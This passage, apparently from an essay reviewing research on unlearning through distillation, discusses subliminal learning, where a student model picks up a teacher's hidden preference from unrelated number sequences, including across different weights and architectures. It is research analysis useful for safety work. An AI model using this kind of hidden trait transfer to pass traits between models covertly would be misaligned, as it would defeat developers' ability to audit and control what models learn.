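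Lee also cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher through unrelated data. For example, a model that favors some animal generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to favor the same animal. Earlier experiments found this only when the two models shared their starting weights. Lee thinks this also helps explain why a student with new random weights doesn't inherit what remains hidden in its teacher.

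More recent evidence weakens this explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences also pass between models with different starting weights, and even between different architectures, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-weight model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the median gain among those students in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

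These experiments are consistent with the results on relearning, since they transfer a preference rather than a capability. A pretrained student already has the concept of a bear and only has to favour it, while a randomly initialised student would have to learn Korean from a teacher whose outputs contain none. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the distillation loss, the transfer dropped sharply, though not to zero, so most of the preference seems to have passed through the teacher's probabilities for those names. This fits the view that a student learns what the teacher's outputs contain, whatever its starting weights.

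The student's starting point still matters in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers who distil their models anyway could get robust unlearning with little extra work. But in on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use after pretraining, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student must already be able to write. If it learned to write from unfiltered text, it has the unwanted knowledge before distillation begins, like the reference student that relearned quickly.
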